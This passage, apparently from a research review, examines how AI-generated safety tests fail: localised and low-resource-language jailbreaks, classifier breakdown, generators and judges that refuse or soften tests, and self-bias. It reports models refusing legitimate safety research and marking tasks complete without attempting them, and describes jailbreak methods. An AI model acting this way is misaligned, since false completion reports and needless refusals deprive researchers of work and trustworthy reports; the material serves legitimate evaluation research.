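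Testers can also supply the local knowledge themselves. Cuevas, Dash and colleagues (2025) did this for disinformation in *Anecdoctoring*. They collected 9,815 fact-checks from 2022 to 2024, in English and Spanish for the United States and in English and Hindi for India. Software grouped related claims into 501 narratives, one of which blamed the COVID-19 vaccine for the deaths of celebrities. For each narrative, GPT-4o drew up a knowledge graph of the people, places and organisations involved and the connections between them. GPT-4o then used the graph to write a request for a misleading tweet and revised it until a judge rated it harmful. Finally, a researcher who knew the language and the country reviewed the request.

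Cuevas and colleagues had GPT-4o write requests from a single claim, all the claims in a narrative, or a knowledge graph. Averaged over four target models, requests written from a single claim succeeded 60% of the time, compared with about 69% for a whole narrative and 74% for a knowledge graph. The smallest target, Llama 3.1 8B, was instead most vulnerable to requests written from single claims. All three methods used real fact-checks, so the study cannot show how much better they work than having a model write requests from memory.

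The names in the claims are stronger evidence that tests need local material. None of the five people who appeared most often in the American narratives were among the top five in the Indian ones. Within each country, the lists were similar across languages. A test built around American politics would therefore miss much of what circulates in India, even in English. However, the approach needs local fact-checkers, and Cuevas and colleagues did not try it in a low-resource language.

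Local detail can also change how a target behaves. Akinode and colleagues took 100 harmful prompts from JailbreakBench, a standard English benchmark, and had native speakers rewrite them with African names and institutions. A request about cheating in online exams became one about school exams in Uganda. In English, GPT-5.2 gave harmful answers to 1% of the original prompts and 7% of the rewritten ones. Across English and the seven African languages, the averages were 3% for the original prompts and 11% for the rewritten ones.

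Language cannot be the whole explanation, because the rate also rose in English. But JailbreakBench has been public since 2024, and developers may have trained their models to refuse its prompts. If so, any rewriting could raise the rate. A version with Canadian details would help show how much of the increase comes from the African details.

*ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite effect for Korean. The researchers wrote prompts about weapons, terrorism and crime in English and Korean. For prompts that mentioned particular places or institutions, they made an American and a Korean version in each language. Switching to Korean lowered the average harm score by 10 points out of 100, and switching to a Korean setting lowered it by more than 4. In one case, Claude Opus 4.5 gave detailed help with obtaining an untraceable gun in Dallas but refused the same request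 about the Korean city of Incheon, citing local law.

Part of the language effect came from the form of the prompts. When the researchers asked directly, without role-play or similar tricks, the reduction was small for closed models and reversed for open ones. Korean also has far more training text than Yoruba or Igbo. The safest conclusion is that a local setting can make a target more or less cautious, and that translating a test without changing its setting will not show which.

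### A safety classifier that stops working

Developers also use classifiers to catch harmful conversations, in their products and as judges in tests. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested how well these classifiers work in ten African languages. It started with questions about sensitive subjects that 155 experts from six African countries, including health workers, lawyers, teachers and religious leaders, wrote for a Google project. For each question, GPT-5 wrote five to eight rules for how a chatbot should respond. Two other models then wrote one conversation that followed the rules and one that broke them, and Google Translate put everything into the African languages.

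The researchers scored each classifier with F1, which combines two measures. *Precision* is the share of flagged conversations that really break the rules, and *recall* is the share of rule-breaking conversations that the classifier flags. The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

Suppose 100 conversations break the rules and a classifier flags 50, 40 of them correctly. Its precision is 80%, its recall is 40% and its F1 is 53%. F1 stays low if either precision or recall is low, so a classifier cannot do well by flagging everything or by flagging only the most obvious case.

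NeMoGuard, a safety classifier from Nvidia, had the most extreme result. Its F1 fell from 36.94 in English to 1.41 when both the rules and the conversations were in African languages. A classifier with no false alarms would score 1.41 if it caught about one violation in 140. DeepSeek 3.1, a large general-purpose model, fell from 98.42 to 80.59, while PolyGuard, a classifier trained on many languages but no African ones, rose slightly from 58.31 to 60.90. NeMoGuard's English score was already poor, partly because it has fixed categories of harm and cannot adapt to new rules. But it had that limitation in every language, so the limitation does not explain the drop.

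The experts' knowledge entered this test only through their questions. GPT-5 set the criteria for a good answer, and Abdullahi and colleagues used a GPT-based score to help decide which translations to keep, discarding every case below 70 out of 100. This filter cut the Igbo test cases from 388 to 98 and removed all those in Tumbuka, a language of southern Africa. Translated conversations in Tumbuka averaged 0.38. The translations may have been terrible, or the scoring model may have been unable to judge Tumbuka. The native speakers who checked the scores could not tell which, because they covered only Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba and Igbo. Either way, the filter removed the most cases from the languages that the software handled worst, where a classifier is also most likely to fail.

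### What has changed since 2023

In 2023, Yong and colleagues got past GPT-4's safeguards by translating harmful prompts into low-resource languages such as Zulu. Anyanwu and colleagues recount that, in the MultiJail study, ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave harmful answers about three times as often in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones.

The gap has since narrowed a great deal. Lee and colleagues repeated the MultiJail test on 13 newer models and found unsafe answers to 24.5% of prompts in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, compared with 22.2% in English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 gave slightly fewer unsafe answers in the low-resource languages, by less than half a percentage point. Gemini 3 Pro gave more unsafe answers in those languages, by 2.8 points, as did Mistral Large 3, by 8.8, and the small Llama 3.1 8B, by 17.4.

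Safety training in English can also carry over to other languages. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) report that Microsoft's Phi-3.5 models behaved surprisingly safely in Chinese, Spanish and Dutch, although Microsoft had safety-trained them only in English. The researchers left open whether this would hold in languages with less training text.

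The MultiJail result may be too favourable. The prompts have been public for years, and Singhania and colleagues suspected in 2025 that developers had tuned their models on them or similar ones. In their tests, targets refused 49% of MultiJail's prompts at the first exchange but only 12% of new prompts that people wrote for the study. The unsafe rate also does not separate refusals from failures to understand. Finally, Swahili, the only African language in MultiJail, had the most training resources of the seven in TukaBench.

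TukaBench includes new prompts and more African languages, and it too shows progress. The share of harmful answers in African languages fell from 23.5% for GPT-4o to 9.3% for GPT-5.2, and the gap with English halved, from 7.0 points to 3.5. Claude Opus 4.8 gave fewer harmful answers in African languages than in English, but the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 gave more than twice as many, 32.6% compared with 13.9%. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have released newer models since, so these figures may overstate the problem for the best ones. GPT-5.2 did not refuse 43% of the harmful Amharic prompts that drew on local situations, though most of those answers were deflections.

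These measurements cover target models, and there is much less evidence on whether generators have improved. The African-language prompts in TukaBench, AfriGuard, UbuntuGuard and the Yoruba and Pidgin study all began as English text. A current model may be able to write a convincing question directly in Yoruba, with the slang and language mixing that translation loses, but none of these studies tested this.

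AI judges are still unreliable in some African languages. Akinode and colleagues had three native speakers label answers in each of six languages and compared the majority verdict with GPT-4.1's. The two verdicts matched on 80% of the answers in Swahili, 61% in Yoruba, 58% in Igbo and 57% in Amharic. Overall agreement was 65% for GPT-4.1 and only slightly higher for newer judges, at 68% for Claude Opus 5 and 70% for Gemini 3.5. Errors this frequent could account for the entire 1.4-point difference in the rate of harmful answers between English and African languages, or could hide a much larger one.

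## Safety-trained models that refuse or soften the tests

A generator that knows the language and the place well may still not write the test. Developers train chatbots to decline harmful requests, and a request for a safety test often looks like one. To check whether a target would help a stalker, the generator has to write convincingly what a stalker might say. A good prompt of this kind is also a working attack, and the generator cannot verify that the person asking for it is a researcher, so refusing may be what the developer trained it to do. Refusals hardly affect tests of flattery, which contain nothing dangerous, but they can remove many of the tests for the most serious harms.

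### Refusal, softening and substitution

Suppose a developer asks for a scenario in which a man wants help to track his former partner's phone without her knowledge. A safety-trained generator can fall short in three ways:

- *Refusal*: it declines to write the scenario.
- *Softening*: it writes a milder one, in which the man asks which city his former partner has moved to.
- *Substitution*: it writes about a safer subject, such as a woman who wants to know whether someone is tracking her phone.

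Refusals are easy to spot in the logs because an apology or error message appears where the scenario should be. If the model instead softens the scenario or substitutes a different one, the logs show a complete scenario filed under the requested category, such as "stalking", and nothing looks wrong. Someone has to compare the scenario with the request to notice the change.

Even refusals are easy to miss. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, which covers their work on a small Brazilian Portuguese model, Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) used Claude to score answers to a set of questions, including six on safety. Claude refused to score two of the six, whatever the answer contained. Anthropic's interface returns such a refusal as a normal response instead of an error, so the software averaged the other four scores. The researchers found the same two scores missing from all eight of the project's earlier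 score files. The comparison between models was still fair because every model had lost the same two questions, but the safety score covered only four questions when it appeared to cover six.

A model working on its own can also mark a job as finished without starting it. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four models would sabotage AI safety research. In some scenarios, the model had a tool to signal that it had completed the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 often used it without attempting the task. If a generator did this, a log that counted finished jobs would show no refusals.

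### How lost tests change the score

In an invented example, a developer asks for 100 tests in each of ten categories, eight mild and two severe. The generator writes every mild test but refuses 60% of the tests in one severe category and 90% in the other. The severe tests fall from 200 to 50, or from 20% of the suite to about 6%. Suppose the target fails 2% of mild tests and 20% of severe ones. The last row of the table shows the result if the generator softens the same 150 tests into mild ones instead of refusing them.

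| | Tests | Severe tests | Failures | Measured failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator writes everything | 1,000 | 200 | 56 | 5.6% |
| Generator refuses 150 severe tests | 850 | 50 | 26 | 3.1% |
| Generator softens 150 severe tests | 1,000 | 50 | 29 | 2.9% |

The target is equally dangerous in all three rows. After refusals, the developer can partly repair the result by reporting each category separately. The two severe categories still show failure rates of 20%, and weighting all ten categories equally brings the overall rate back to 5.6%. After softening, this does not work because the severe categories show rates of only 9.2% and 3.8%.

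The repair also works only if the remaining tests are typical of the ones the generator refused. A generator probably refuses the worst requests first, so the remaining tests are likely to be milder. There may also be very few of them. If a category has only ten tests left and the true failure rate is 20%, there is an 11% chance of seeing no failures.

Pass rates on real benchmarks differ enough that the mix of tests can noticeably change a suite's overall failure rate. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) analyses results from HELM Safety, a public collection of safety benchmarks, and counts an answer as a pass only if both judges gave it a perfect score. Pass rates were 92% to 94% on the older refusal datasets and 67% on HarmBench. If a suite took 80% of its tests from the older datasets and 20% from HarmBench, the failure rate would be about 12%. Cutting HarmBench's share to 6% would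 lower it to about 8.5% without any change in the models. The danger of HarmBench's requests is only part of the reason it is harder, since about a quarter of them ask for copyrighted text.

### Published cases of refusal

Refusals are common enough that toolmakers design around them. Gupta and colleagues say that Bloom's later stages reuse the first stage's account of the behaviour to keep the models on track and to "prevent safety refusals".

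The clearest published rates are for judges. Azime and colleagues tested three models as judges for AfriGuard, their dataset in ten African languages. The table shows the share of judgments that failed or were blocked after up to three retries.

| Judge | Unsafe prompts, English | Unsafe prompts, African languages | Safe prompts, English | Safe prompts, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 63% | 71% | 3% | 11% |
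| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5% | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |

The researchers stopped the Claude trial early because so many judgments failed that continuing would have wasted money. Most of the failures were on unsafe prompts, which a safety test most needs to score. Gemini's failure rate was seven times as high in African languages as in English, so using it would have removed over a third of the unsafe items in languages that already have few tests.

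A judge's refusals bias the score even more if they depend on the target's answer. Suppose a target gives 20 harmful answers to 100 prompts, and the judge refuses to score 10 of the harmful ones. The developer then sees 10 harmful answers among 90 scored answers, a rate of 11% instead of 20%.

Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, had trouble with both judges and auditors while studying how background material affects Petri's results. Their first judge, Claude Sonnet 5, refused too often, so they replaced it with a panel of three open models. GPT-5.6 Sol worked as an auditor in tests of sycophancy and of cheating on coding tasks. But when the researchers used it to test whether targets would follow harmful instructions, the system flagged its calls as a possible cybersecurity risk and refused them in two of the three conditions.

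Slater and colleagues reported GPT-5.6 Sol's refusals as missing data and left its audits out of their analysis of harmful instructions. That left Grok 4.5, which they had chosen as an example of a model with fewer guardrails, as the only auditor for that behaviour. Grok 4.5 was also the target in half of the remaining audits, so the refusals made the test more circular as well as smaller.

GPT-5.6 Sol refused almost nothing as a judge for Azime and colleagues, but a low refusal rate in one role does not guarantee a low rate in another. The UK AI Security Institute had a similar experience with Sonnet 4.5, which Souly and colleagues used as their auditor throughout because it had done best in early trials. Yet it refused to help a researcher format the descriptions of the study's own scenarios, objecting to studies of deception and dangerous abilities. As a target, it often refused safety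 research, such as work to make a model less inclined to preserve itself. The older Opus 4.1 refused such tasks much less often, and the team saw no similar refusals from GPT-5.

There is less evidence on how often generators refuse. Azime and colleagues chose Grok 3 partly because other models refused sensitive topics. They aimed for about 2,000 prompts per language and got at least 1,962 in each, so refusals and quality filtering together removed no more than 2%. Three native speakers then labelled each prompt as safe or unsafe and assigned it to a category of harm. These labels would show whether a prompt had become harmless or changed subject, but not whether it had become milder, because a milder prompt would still count as unsafe.

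### Evidence of softening

Some newer safety training could make softening more common. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI trains models to offer safe, useful help where they might once have refused outright. In its experiments, this made answers consistently more helpful, even for users with malicious aims, without making them less safe. This is good in a chatbot, but a model trained this way and asked to write a stalker's message for a test might write something useful and harmless instead. The experiments scored answers to users, so this effect on test writing is plausible but unproven.

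One of Bloom's experiments shows how much the tone of a test can depend on the model that writes it. Gupta and colleagues had different models write political questions for a test of bias. GPT-5's questions were largely neutral, while Grok 4 wrote more questions with a Democratic slant than any other model. GPT-5's test was milder, because a target that answers neutral questions fairly may still give a biased answer to a loaded one. The mildness may have had nothing to do with GPT-5's safety training, but either way the developer receives a full set of questions and no sign that another model would have written harder ones.

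Auditors can also make a test harsher than the researcher intended. In one scenario from Souly and colleagues, the target was supposed to help improve a model's mathematics. The auditor sometimes changed the task to teaching the model to solve students' homework instead of explaining it, and some targets refused. The researchers traced the change to instructions that pressed the auditor to find misalignment, and removed those instructions.

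Filters that make tests more realistic may also soften them. In Petri 2.0, a classifier checks each of the auditor's actions and requests a rewrite if one seems implausible. But many scenarios depend on something unusual, such as giving the target access to sensitive information. Anthropic acknowledges that the boundary between unusual and implausible is often unclear and that the classifier sometimes intervenes when it shouldn't. An unnecessary rewrite could remove the element that made the test severe.

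Safeguards outside a model can change which model writes the test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 explains that when a classifier blocks a request, a less capable model may answer instead. A researcher using Fable 5.1 to write tests could therefore receive scenarios about computer crime from an older model, and to know this would need a record of which model answered.

A developer can also weaken a model's help without telling the user. A commenter in the Hacker News thread *System Card* quoted Anthropic's original description of limits on Claude Fable 5's help with building advanced language models, which said the limits "will not be visible to the user". Anthropic later revised these safeguards, and the changelog in its *Claude Fable 5* system card describes them as no longer different in kind from the model's other safeguards. The limits applied to tasks such as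 designing AI chips, not to writing tests, but a researcher could not easily detect a similar hidden limit on a model that writes tests.

These examples show that softening can happen, but not how common it is. *Guardians and Offenders* (2025), a survey of research on harmful text, concludes that automated red teaming now beats human-written prompts on success rate and diversity, but neither measures severity. A generator that draws rude replies with 50 of its 100 prompts has a higher success rate than one that draws workable plans for a crime with 10 of 100. Researchers could compare severity by giving people and a generator the same briefs, mixing the resulting prompts, and having raters rank them without knowing which prompts came from the generator.

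### Ways to recover the severe tests

AI companies can avoid many refusals by using a *helpful-only* model, a version from training that has no safeguards. They can use it as the target of a test to find out what a model could do if its safeguards failed. In July 2026, Anthropic tested whether the helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5 could run an online influence campaign. The fully trained version refused these tasks, so testing it alone would have shown little about its abilities.

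Helpful-only models can also be used as auditors. Anthropic audited Claude Mythos 5.1 with both Claude Mythos 5 and a helpful-only variant of it. Both auditors ran the same conversation scenarios, but Anthropic's charts average their results. Publishing the results separately would give a fairly direct measure of how much safety training softens an auditor. Other sources of circularity would remain, because both auditors and the judge, Mythos 5, came from the same family as the target. A helpful-only generator also has no more information about Yoruba or Ghanaian taboos than the ordinary version.

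Outside testers can sometimes apply for fewer restrictions. Anthropic offers vetted people and organisations Mythos 5.1 with looser safeguards on biology, and as of September 2026 it planned to loosen those on cybersecurity too. This helps with tests in those two fields but not with tests about stalking or self-harm. Mythos 5.1 still has its safety training, and it refused malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models. Anthropic separately gives some outside evaluators versions without harmlessness training, but it chooses the evaluators.

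People can write the tests that a generator will not write. In the invented example, they would need to write only 150 of the 1,000 tests. The researchers who compared six safety judges did this for their violent questions. However, writing about violence and abuse can be distressing, and Azime and colleagues used a model partly to spare people that exposure. Mixing human and model authors also complicates comparisons between categories, because a higher failure rate in the severe categories could partly reflect how people write.

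The easiest remedy is to report refusals as missing data. Menezes and colleagues now print the number of scored answers beside each average and list the judge's refusals for each model. They recommend that other researchers record refusals for each test item. A developer could do the same for models that write tests by listing how many tests it requested, received and scored in each category.

These counts also show how uncertain the result is. In the example with 150 refusals, the target failed 26 of the 850 tests it received. Its failure rate on the full suite would be between 2.6%, if it passed all the missing tests, and 17.6%, if it failed them all. Reporting this wide range is more honest than reporting a single figure of 3.1%. There is no such count for softened tests, so someone has to read a sample from each category and compare it with the requests.

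### Who has access to unrestricted models

AI companies have a good reason to keep helpful-only models internal. A model that will write any attack on request is as useful to criminals as to testers, and a company cannot take back a leaked copy. Restricting access protects the public from that risk but also gives developers an advantage over the people who check their work.

Universities, journalists and small companies mostly have to use either generators that refuse or soften severe tests, or the few public models with looser safeguards. Azime and colleagues used versions of Grok for this reason, as did Slater and colleagues. If many researchers do the same, one model family's blind spots will affect severe tests across the field.

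Even government institutes that test AI models depend on what each company agrees to share. At one such institute, Souly and colleagues could read the full reasoning of the three Claude models they tested, but not that of GPT-5.

Unequal access can also penalise a developer for testing thoroughly. In the invented example, a company with an unrestricted generator would measure a failure rate of 5.6%, while a university testing an equally dangerous rival model with a generator that refuses would measure 3.1%. If both published their results, the company's model would appear less safe because it had been tested more thoroughly.

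## Tests that favour the model that wrote them

A generator may write tests that suit itself even if it never refuses or softens a request. *Self-bias* is the advantage a model gains on a test that it wrote or graded, or both. Students who set and marked their own exam would have a similar advantage. They would pick topics they knew, phrase the questions in their own way, and mark their own misunderstandings as correct.

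The two main studies of self-bias, both from 2025, used tests of ability such as translation and mathematics. Such tests are easier to study than safety tests because people agree more about what a good answer is.

### Three translators that each came first

In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 tested each other's translations into English. Each model wrote 200 texts in Bemba, a language of Zambia, following instructions that varied the topic, length and style. All three models translated every text, and the model that wrote it graded the translations from 1 to 6. The researchers repeated this with Aymara, Kurdish and Luo.

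They ranked the translations of each text by grade, with 1 for the best. The table shows the average ranks across the four languages. These averages are well below 2 because many translations tied.

| Test written and graded by | Gemini's place | GPT's place | Claude's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 1.222 | 1.525 | 1.564 |
| GPT | 1.509 | 1.222 | 1.782 |
| Claude | 1.457 | 1.506 | 1.123 |

Each model came first on its own test. If we leave out each model's score on its own test, the results are consistent with a single ranking of Gemini first, GPT second and Claude third. Gemini beat GPT on Claude's test and Claude on GPT's test, and GPT narrowly beat Claude on Gemini's test. Claude lost to Gemini and GPT in these comparisons but came first on its own test by a wide margin.

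Xu and colleagues define self-bias as

self-bias = a model's ranking of itself − its average ranking by the other models.

For Claude, this gives 1.123 − (1.564 + 1.782) ÷ 2 = −0.55. Lower places are better, so a negative number means a model ranks itself more favourably than the others rank it. The figures for GPT and Gemini were −0.29 and −0.26.

The formula uses the other models' rankings as a substitute for the truth, but those models favour themselves too. Suppose three equally good models rank their own and each other's translations, with no ties. Two always put themselves first and rank the other two at random, while the third is fair. The fair model gives itself an average place of 2, but the other two give it an average of 2.5, so its self-bias comes out as −0.5. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they measure relative preference. Their results are therefore better evidence that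 the models favour themselves than of how strongly any one of them does.

Self-bias matters most when models are close in ability. When the same three models tested three weaker open models in Bemba, they all ranked the open models in the same order.

### Writing and grading measured separately

The researchers isolated the effect of writing by having MetricX-QE, a program that scores translations, grade the translations of the model-written texts. They isolated the effect of grading by having the three models grade translations of texts that people had written.

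| Self-bias | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing only | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Grading only | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |
| Writing and grading | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the two effects compound. The first and last rows support this conclusion, since self-bias grew for all three models when the model that wrote the test also graded it. The middle row supports it only for Claude, whose self-bias was highest when it did both. Gemini and GPT showed more self-bias when grading human-written texts than when writing and grading together. The researchers warn that the middle row is not directly comparable because it uses different texts. For all three models, though, grading seems to have contributed more than writing, so having a person write the test would not remove most of the problem.

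### Why low-resource languages make it worse

A model that is weak in Bemba may use a narrow set of words and phrases. Xu and colleagues think that each model translates text containing its own patterns better than other models do, and that as a grader it may also recognise and prefer those patterns. In Bemba and Aymara, texts by the same model resembled each other more than they resembled other models' texts, even when the topics differed. All three models also used a less varied vocabulary than human writers.

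The researchers classed a text as degenerated if it contained at least ten repeated sequences of four words. This was true of 22.3% of Gemini's texts in Bemba and Aymara, 5.8% of GPT's and none of Claude's. In one Aymara text about mobile phones, Gemini began to list what people use them for, then repeated a single word dozens of times. When it translated the text into English, it dropped the repetition and ended the sentence with "various other activities".

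A model that removes repetition from its own degenerated text in this way gains an advantage over rivals that translate the repetition faithfully. But this seldom happened. The published percentages imply that, of Gemini's 89 degenerated texts, Gemini removed the repetition from 12, GPT from 8 and Claude from 5. On GPT's 23 degenerated texts, GPT did no better than the others. Repetition also cannot explain why Claude, whose texts never degenerated, had the largest overall self-bias, or why GPT gained more from writing the texts than Gemini did.

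Reversing the direction of translation gives stronger evidence for the wider explanation. When the models wrote in English and translated into Bemba or Aymara, self-bias was between −0.15 and 0.14, compared with between −0.16 and −0.62 in the opposite direction. The models' English texts were about equally varied, so no model's writing stood out. Choosing only the most varied of each model's texts reduced the self-bias that came from writing the texts.

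Gemini showed no self-bias in Kurdish (0.005). Xu and colleagues suggest this is because Kurdish has more training text than the other three languages. GPT and Claude also had their smallest self-bias in Kurdish, which fits this explanation. But Claude's was still −0.43, so self-bias can persist even in a somewhat better-resourced language.

In another experiment, the models wrote and graded open-ended questions like those on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. This experiment is closer to a safety test because the questions have no single right answer.

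| Self-bias | English | Korean | Bemba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | −0.02 | 0.07 | −0.39 |
| GPT | −0.21 | −0.21 | −0.22 |
| Claude | 0.01 | −0.04 | −0.18 |

Gemini and Claude followed the expected pattern, with little self-bias in the languages they handle well. GPT's self-bias was the same in all three languages, so a shortage of training text cannot be its main cause.

In translation, models may also show low self-bias in a major language because the grades are already close to the maximum. When the researchers tested Chinese, the average grades for all three models were between 5.5 and 6.0 out of 6. Each model still gave itself the highest average, but by at most 0.09 points.

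### Mistakes copied into the answer key

In *SILENCER*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) studied tests with definite right answers. They had seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, write multiple-choice questions and answer keys in mathematics and language understanding. All seven models took every test, plus a human-written benchmark in each subject.

Some tests are harder than others, so the researchers compared *relative performance*, which is a model's score divided by the average score of a group of reference models. Self-bias is then

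self-bias = relative performance on the model's own test − relative performance on the human-written test.

In an invented example, a model scores 66% on its own test and the group averages 60%, so the model's relative performance is 1.10. On the human-written test, the model and the group both score 50%, so its relative performance is 1.00. The model's self-bias is the difference, 0.10.

The average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. The seven models were also the reference group, so their relative performance on the human-written test averages exactly 1. The mathematics result therefore means that, on average, models scored about 10% above the group's average on the tests they wrote.

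Yuan and colleagues found signs that two of the seven models had seen the human-written mathematics questions in training, and that four had seen the human-written questions on language understanding. Those models did unusually well on the human-written test, which made their self-bias look too small and the other models' look too large. These errors cancel when all seven models are averaged, but they make the figures for individual models unreliable.

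The researchers then measured three possible causes separately.

| Cause | How they isolated it | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | Human-written questions with the generator's answer key | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Choice of subject | The generator's questions, reworded and answered by a stand-in for people | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Style | Human-written questions and answers, with the questions reworded by the generator | 0.021 | 0.006 |

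The three effects overlap, so their sum is larger than the total self-bias. Wrong labels account for 67% of that sum in mathematics and 80% in language understanding.

Errors in the answer key matter so much because the model that wrote the key tends to repeat them when it takes the test. In an invented example, models A and B can each answer 88 of 100 questions correctly. Model A writes the key and gets the other 12 answers wrong.

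| | Marks on the 88 correct labels | Marks on the 12 wrong labels | Score | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 85 | 9 | 94% | 88% |
| Model B | 82 | 1 | 83% | 88% |

Model A repeats nine of its own mistakes and gains a mark for each, while Model B gives the right answer to six of the mislabelled questions and loses a mark for each. The test shows an 11-point gap between two equally good models. A 12% error rate is realistic, because OpenAI's o3-mini judged about that share of the labels in the generated mathematics tests to be wrong.

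Yuan and colleagues also prove that models gain on average from marking their own work. Let pᵢ(y) be the probability that model i gives the answer y, both when it writes the key and when it takes the test. The chance that its answer matches its own key is the sum of pᵢ(y)² over all possible answers. For T models, the average chance of a match on their own keys exceeds the average over all pairings of key and test-taker by

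(1 ÷ 2T²) × Σᵢ Σⱼ Σ_y [pᵢ(y) − pⱼ(y)]².

A sum of squares cannot be negative, so models on average never lose by writing their own keys, though a particular model might. The average gain is zero only if all the models give each answer with the same probability. Even then, the key could be full of mistakes, and every model would earn marks for making the same ones. Self-bias would not reveal those mistakes, because it measures a model's advantage over the others.

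These experiments also used o3-mini in place of people, because having people reword and answer so many questions was impractical. Like o3-mini, two of the seven generators were OpenAI models. If o3-mini shares some of their mistakes, it would have marked those mistakes as correct, and the models would have appeared to choose subjects they were good at. The result for wrong labels is more reliable, because people wrote the questions and answer key used in that comparison.

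### Self-bias when the answer key is sound

*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that self-bias can remain even with a reliable answer key, which suggests that wrong labels are not its only cause. The paper tests how well models judge pairs of conversations, one of which contains a single deliberate flaw. The judge has to identify the worse conversation, the turn with the flaw and the type of flaw. The software chooses all three before the generator writes anything, and a separate model checks that the flaw appears where it should.

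GPT-5.5 wrote the main set of conversations and ranked second out of 21 judges on it. When Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a new set, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third. The other 19 models stayed in almost the same order, with Gemini 3.1 Pro first both times. The exact places are uncertain because the second set had only 107 usable pairs, which no person checked. But each of the two models that wrote the tests ranked much higher on its own set, as expected from self-bias. Both are much newer than the models in the 2025 studies.

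In *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval* (Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown, 2025), models asked each other what a piece of code would output. Running the code gives the right answer, so there are no wrong labels. The models could still write questions that favoured themselves, but they had been told that they would earn points for answering questions correctly and that the exercise was a competition. This shows that models can tailor a test to their own strengths when they have a reason to, but it doesn't show that they do so when asked for a neutral test.

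Other researchers have looked for self-bias and found none. *MentalBench* (2026) tests psychiatric diagnosis with cases written by three models. GPT-5.1 was right on 35.5% of its own cases, 36.7% of Gemini's and 36.0% of Qwen's. In *MultivationBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about people's motives, models from the same families as the task-writing models did better than others overall, but their lead was no larger on the model-written tasks.

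The results are probably mixed because the generator decides more in some of these tests than in others. *MentalBench*, for example, takes its criteria from the standard American manual of psychiatric diagnosis, which limits how far a generator's misunderstandings can affect the answer key. But the *RankJudge* answers were also fixed in advance, and its two generators still gained an advantage. A developer therefore cannot rely on a test's design to rule out self-bias, and has to check by generating the test with a different model.

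### What carries over to safety tests

In an ability test, the generator's strengths raise its own score. A safety test aims to make the target fail, so a generator that can predict its own family's behaviour well could lower that family's score. For example, a generator from a family that flatters too readily might write stories that draw out excessive praise, which would raise the measured failure rate. It might also fail to classify such praise as a fault and write scenarios that never provoke it, which would lower the rate. The ability tests cannot show which effect is larger.

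The problem of wrong labels carries over more directly to safety tests. Most have no answer key, but when the generator also writes the judge's scoring scale, as in Petri Bloom, a target that shares the generator's misjudgements will pass. In the same way, a mathematics test with a wrong answer key gives a mark to a target that makes the same mistake.

The findings about low-resource languages also apply, since a generator has to write fluent text whatever the test is for. Self-bias was small when the models in Xu and colleagues' study wrote in English, which offers some support for writing tests in English and then translating them, although this loses local phrasing.

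Few studies directly measure self-bias on safety tests. One that does is *JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether models resist unethical medical requests in Japanese. Models from four families wrote conversations in which a user gradually pushes the tested model towards a harmful answer, such as advice on how to make uninsured foreign patients pay before treatment. A DeepSeek model and an OpenAI model scored each reply from 1 to 10, where 10 is safest.

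For Claude, Gemini and Qwen models, the researchers compared 300 conversations written by the tested model's own family with 300 written by others. They adjusted the scores for each model's overall safety and each conversation's difficulty across all models. Claude models scored 1.11 points lower on their own family's conversations, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Gemini and Qwen models scored 0.05 and 0.09 points lower, which could easily be chance.

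Liu and colleagues conclude that no family benefited from familiarity, and that Claude's high safety ranking is, if anything, too low. But Claude's result could also arise if it writes milder conversations. Suppose that on other families' conversations, the average model scores 6 and Claude scores 9, a lead of 3 points. On Claude's milder conversations, the average model might score 8 and Claude 10, a lead of only 2. After the adjustment, Claude would appear to do one point worse on its own family's conversations even though its actual score had risen. The adjusted figures alone cannot distinguish a generator that targets its own family's weaknesses from one that writes milder tests.

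The way the researchers selected their questions may have hidden a more serious problem, faults that the model families share. Five models wrote 3,350 questions meant to be harmful, and five others from the same families then answered them. The researchers kept only the 1,935 questions that at least two of these five refused. This removed questions that were not harmful, but it also removed any harmful question that four or five of the models did not refuse. Those are the questions most likely to reveal a shared fault. The researchers compared each family's own conversations with those of other families only after this filter, so the comparison could not detect the loss.

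The *JMedEthicBench* comparison also measures only the bias that comes from writing a test, because the judges came from outside the three model families. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, grading contributed more to self-bias than writing did. None of the studies described here measured self-bias on a safety test that one model both wrote and graded, so the size of the bias in that case is unknown.

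A generator can also change the results for every model, not just its own family. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) measures how well models can tell a test from real use. Six models each wrote transcripts of ordinary use, and all six estimated how likely each transcript was to be a test. Which model wrote a transcript explained 11% of the variation in these estimates. All six models rated Claude's transcripts as less likely to be tests than those by GPT and Gemini. If the same holds for safety tests, and if models behave better when a scenario looks like a test, switching to a generator that writes more realistic scenarios could raise the failure rate of every model tested.

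## How results change with the model that conducts the test

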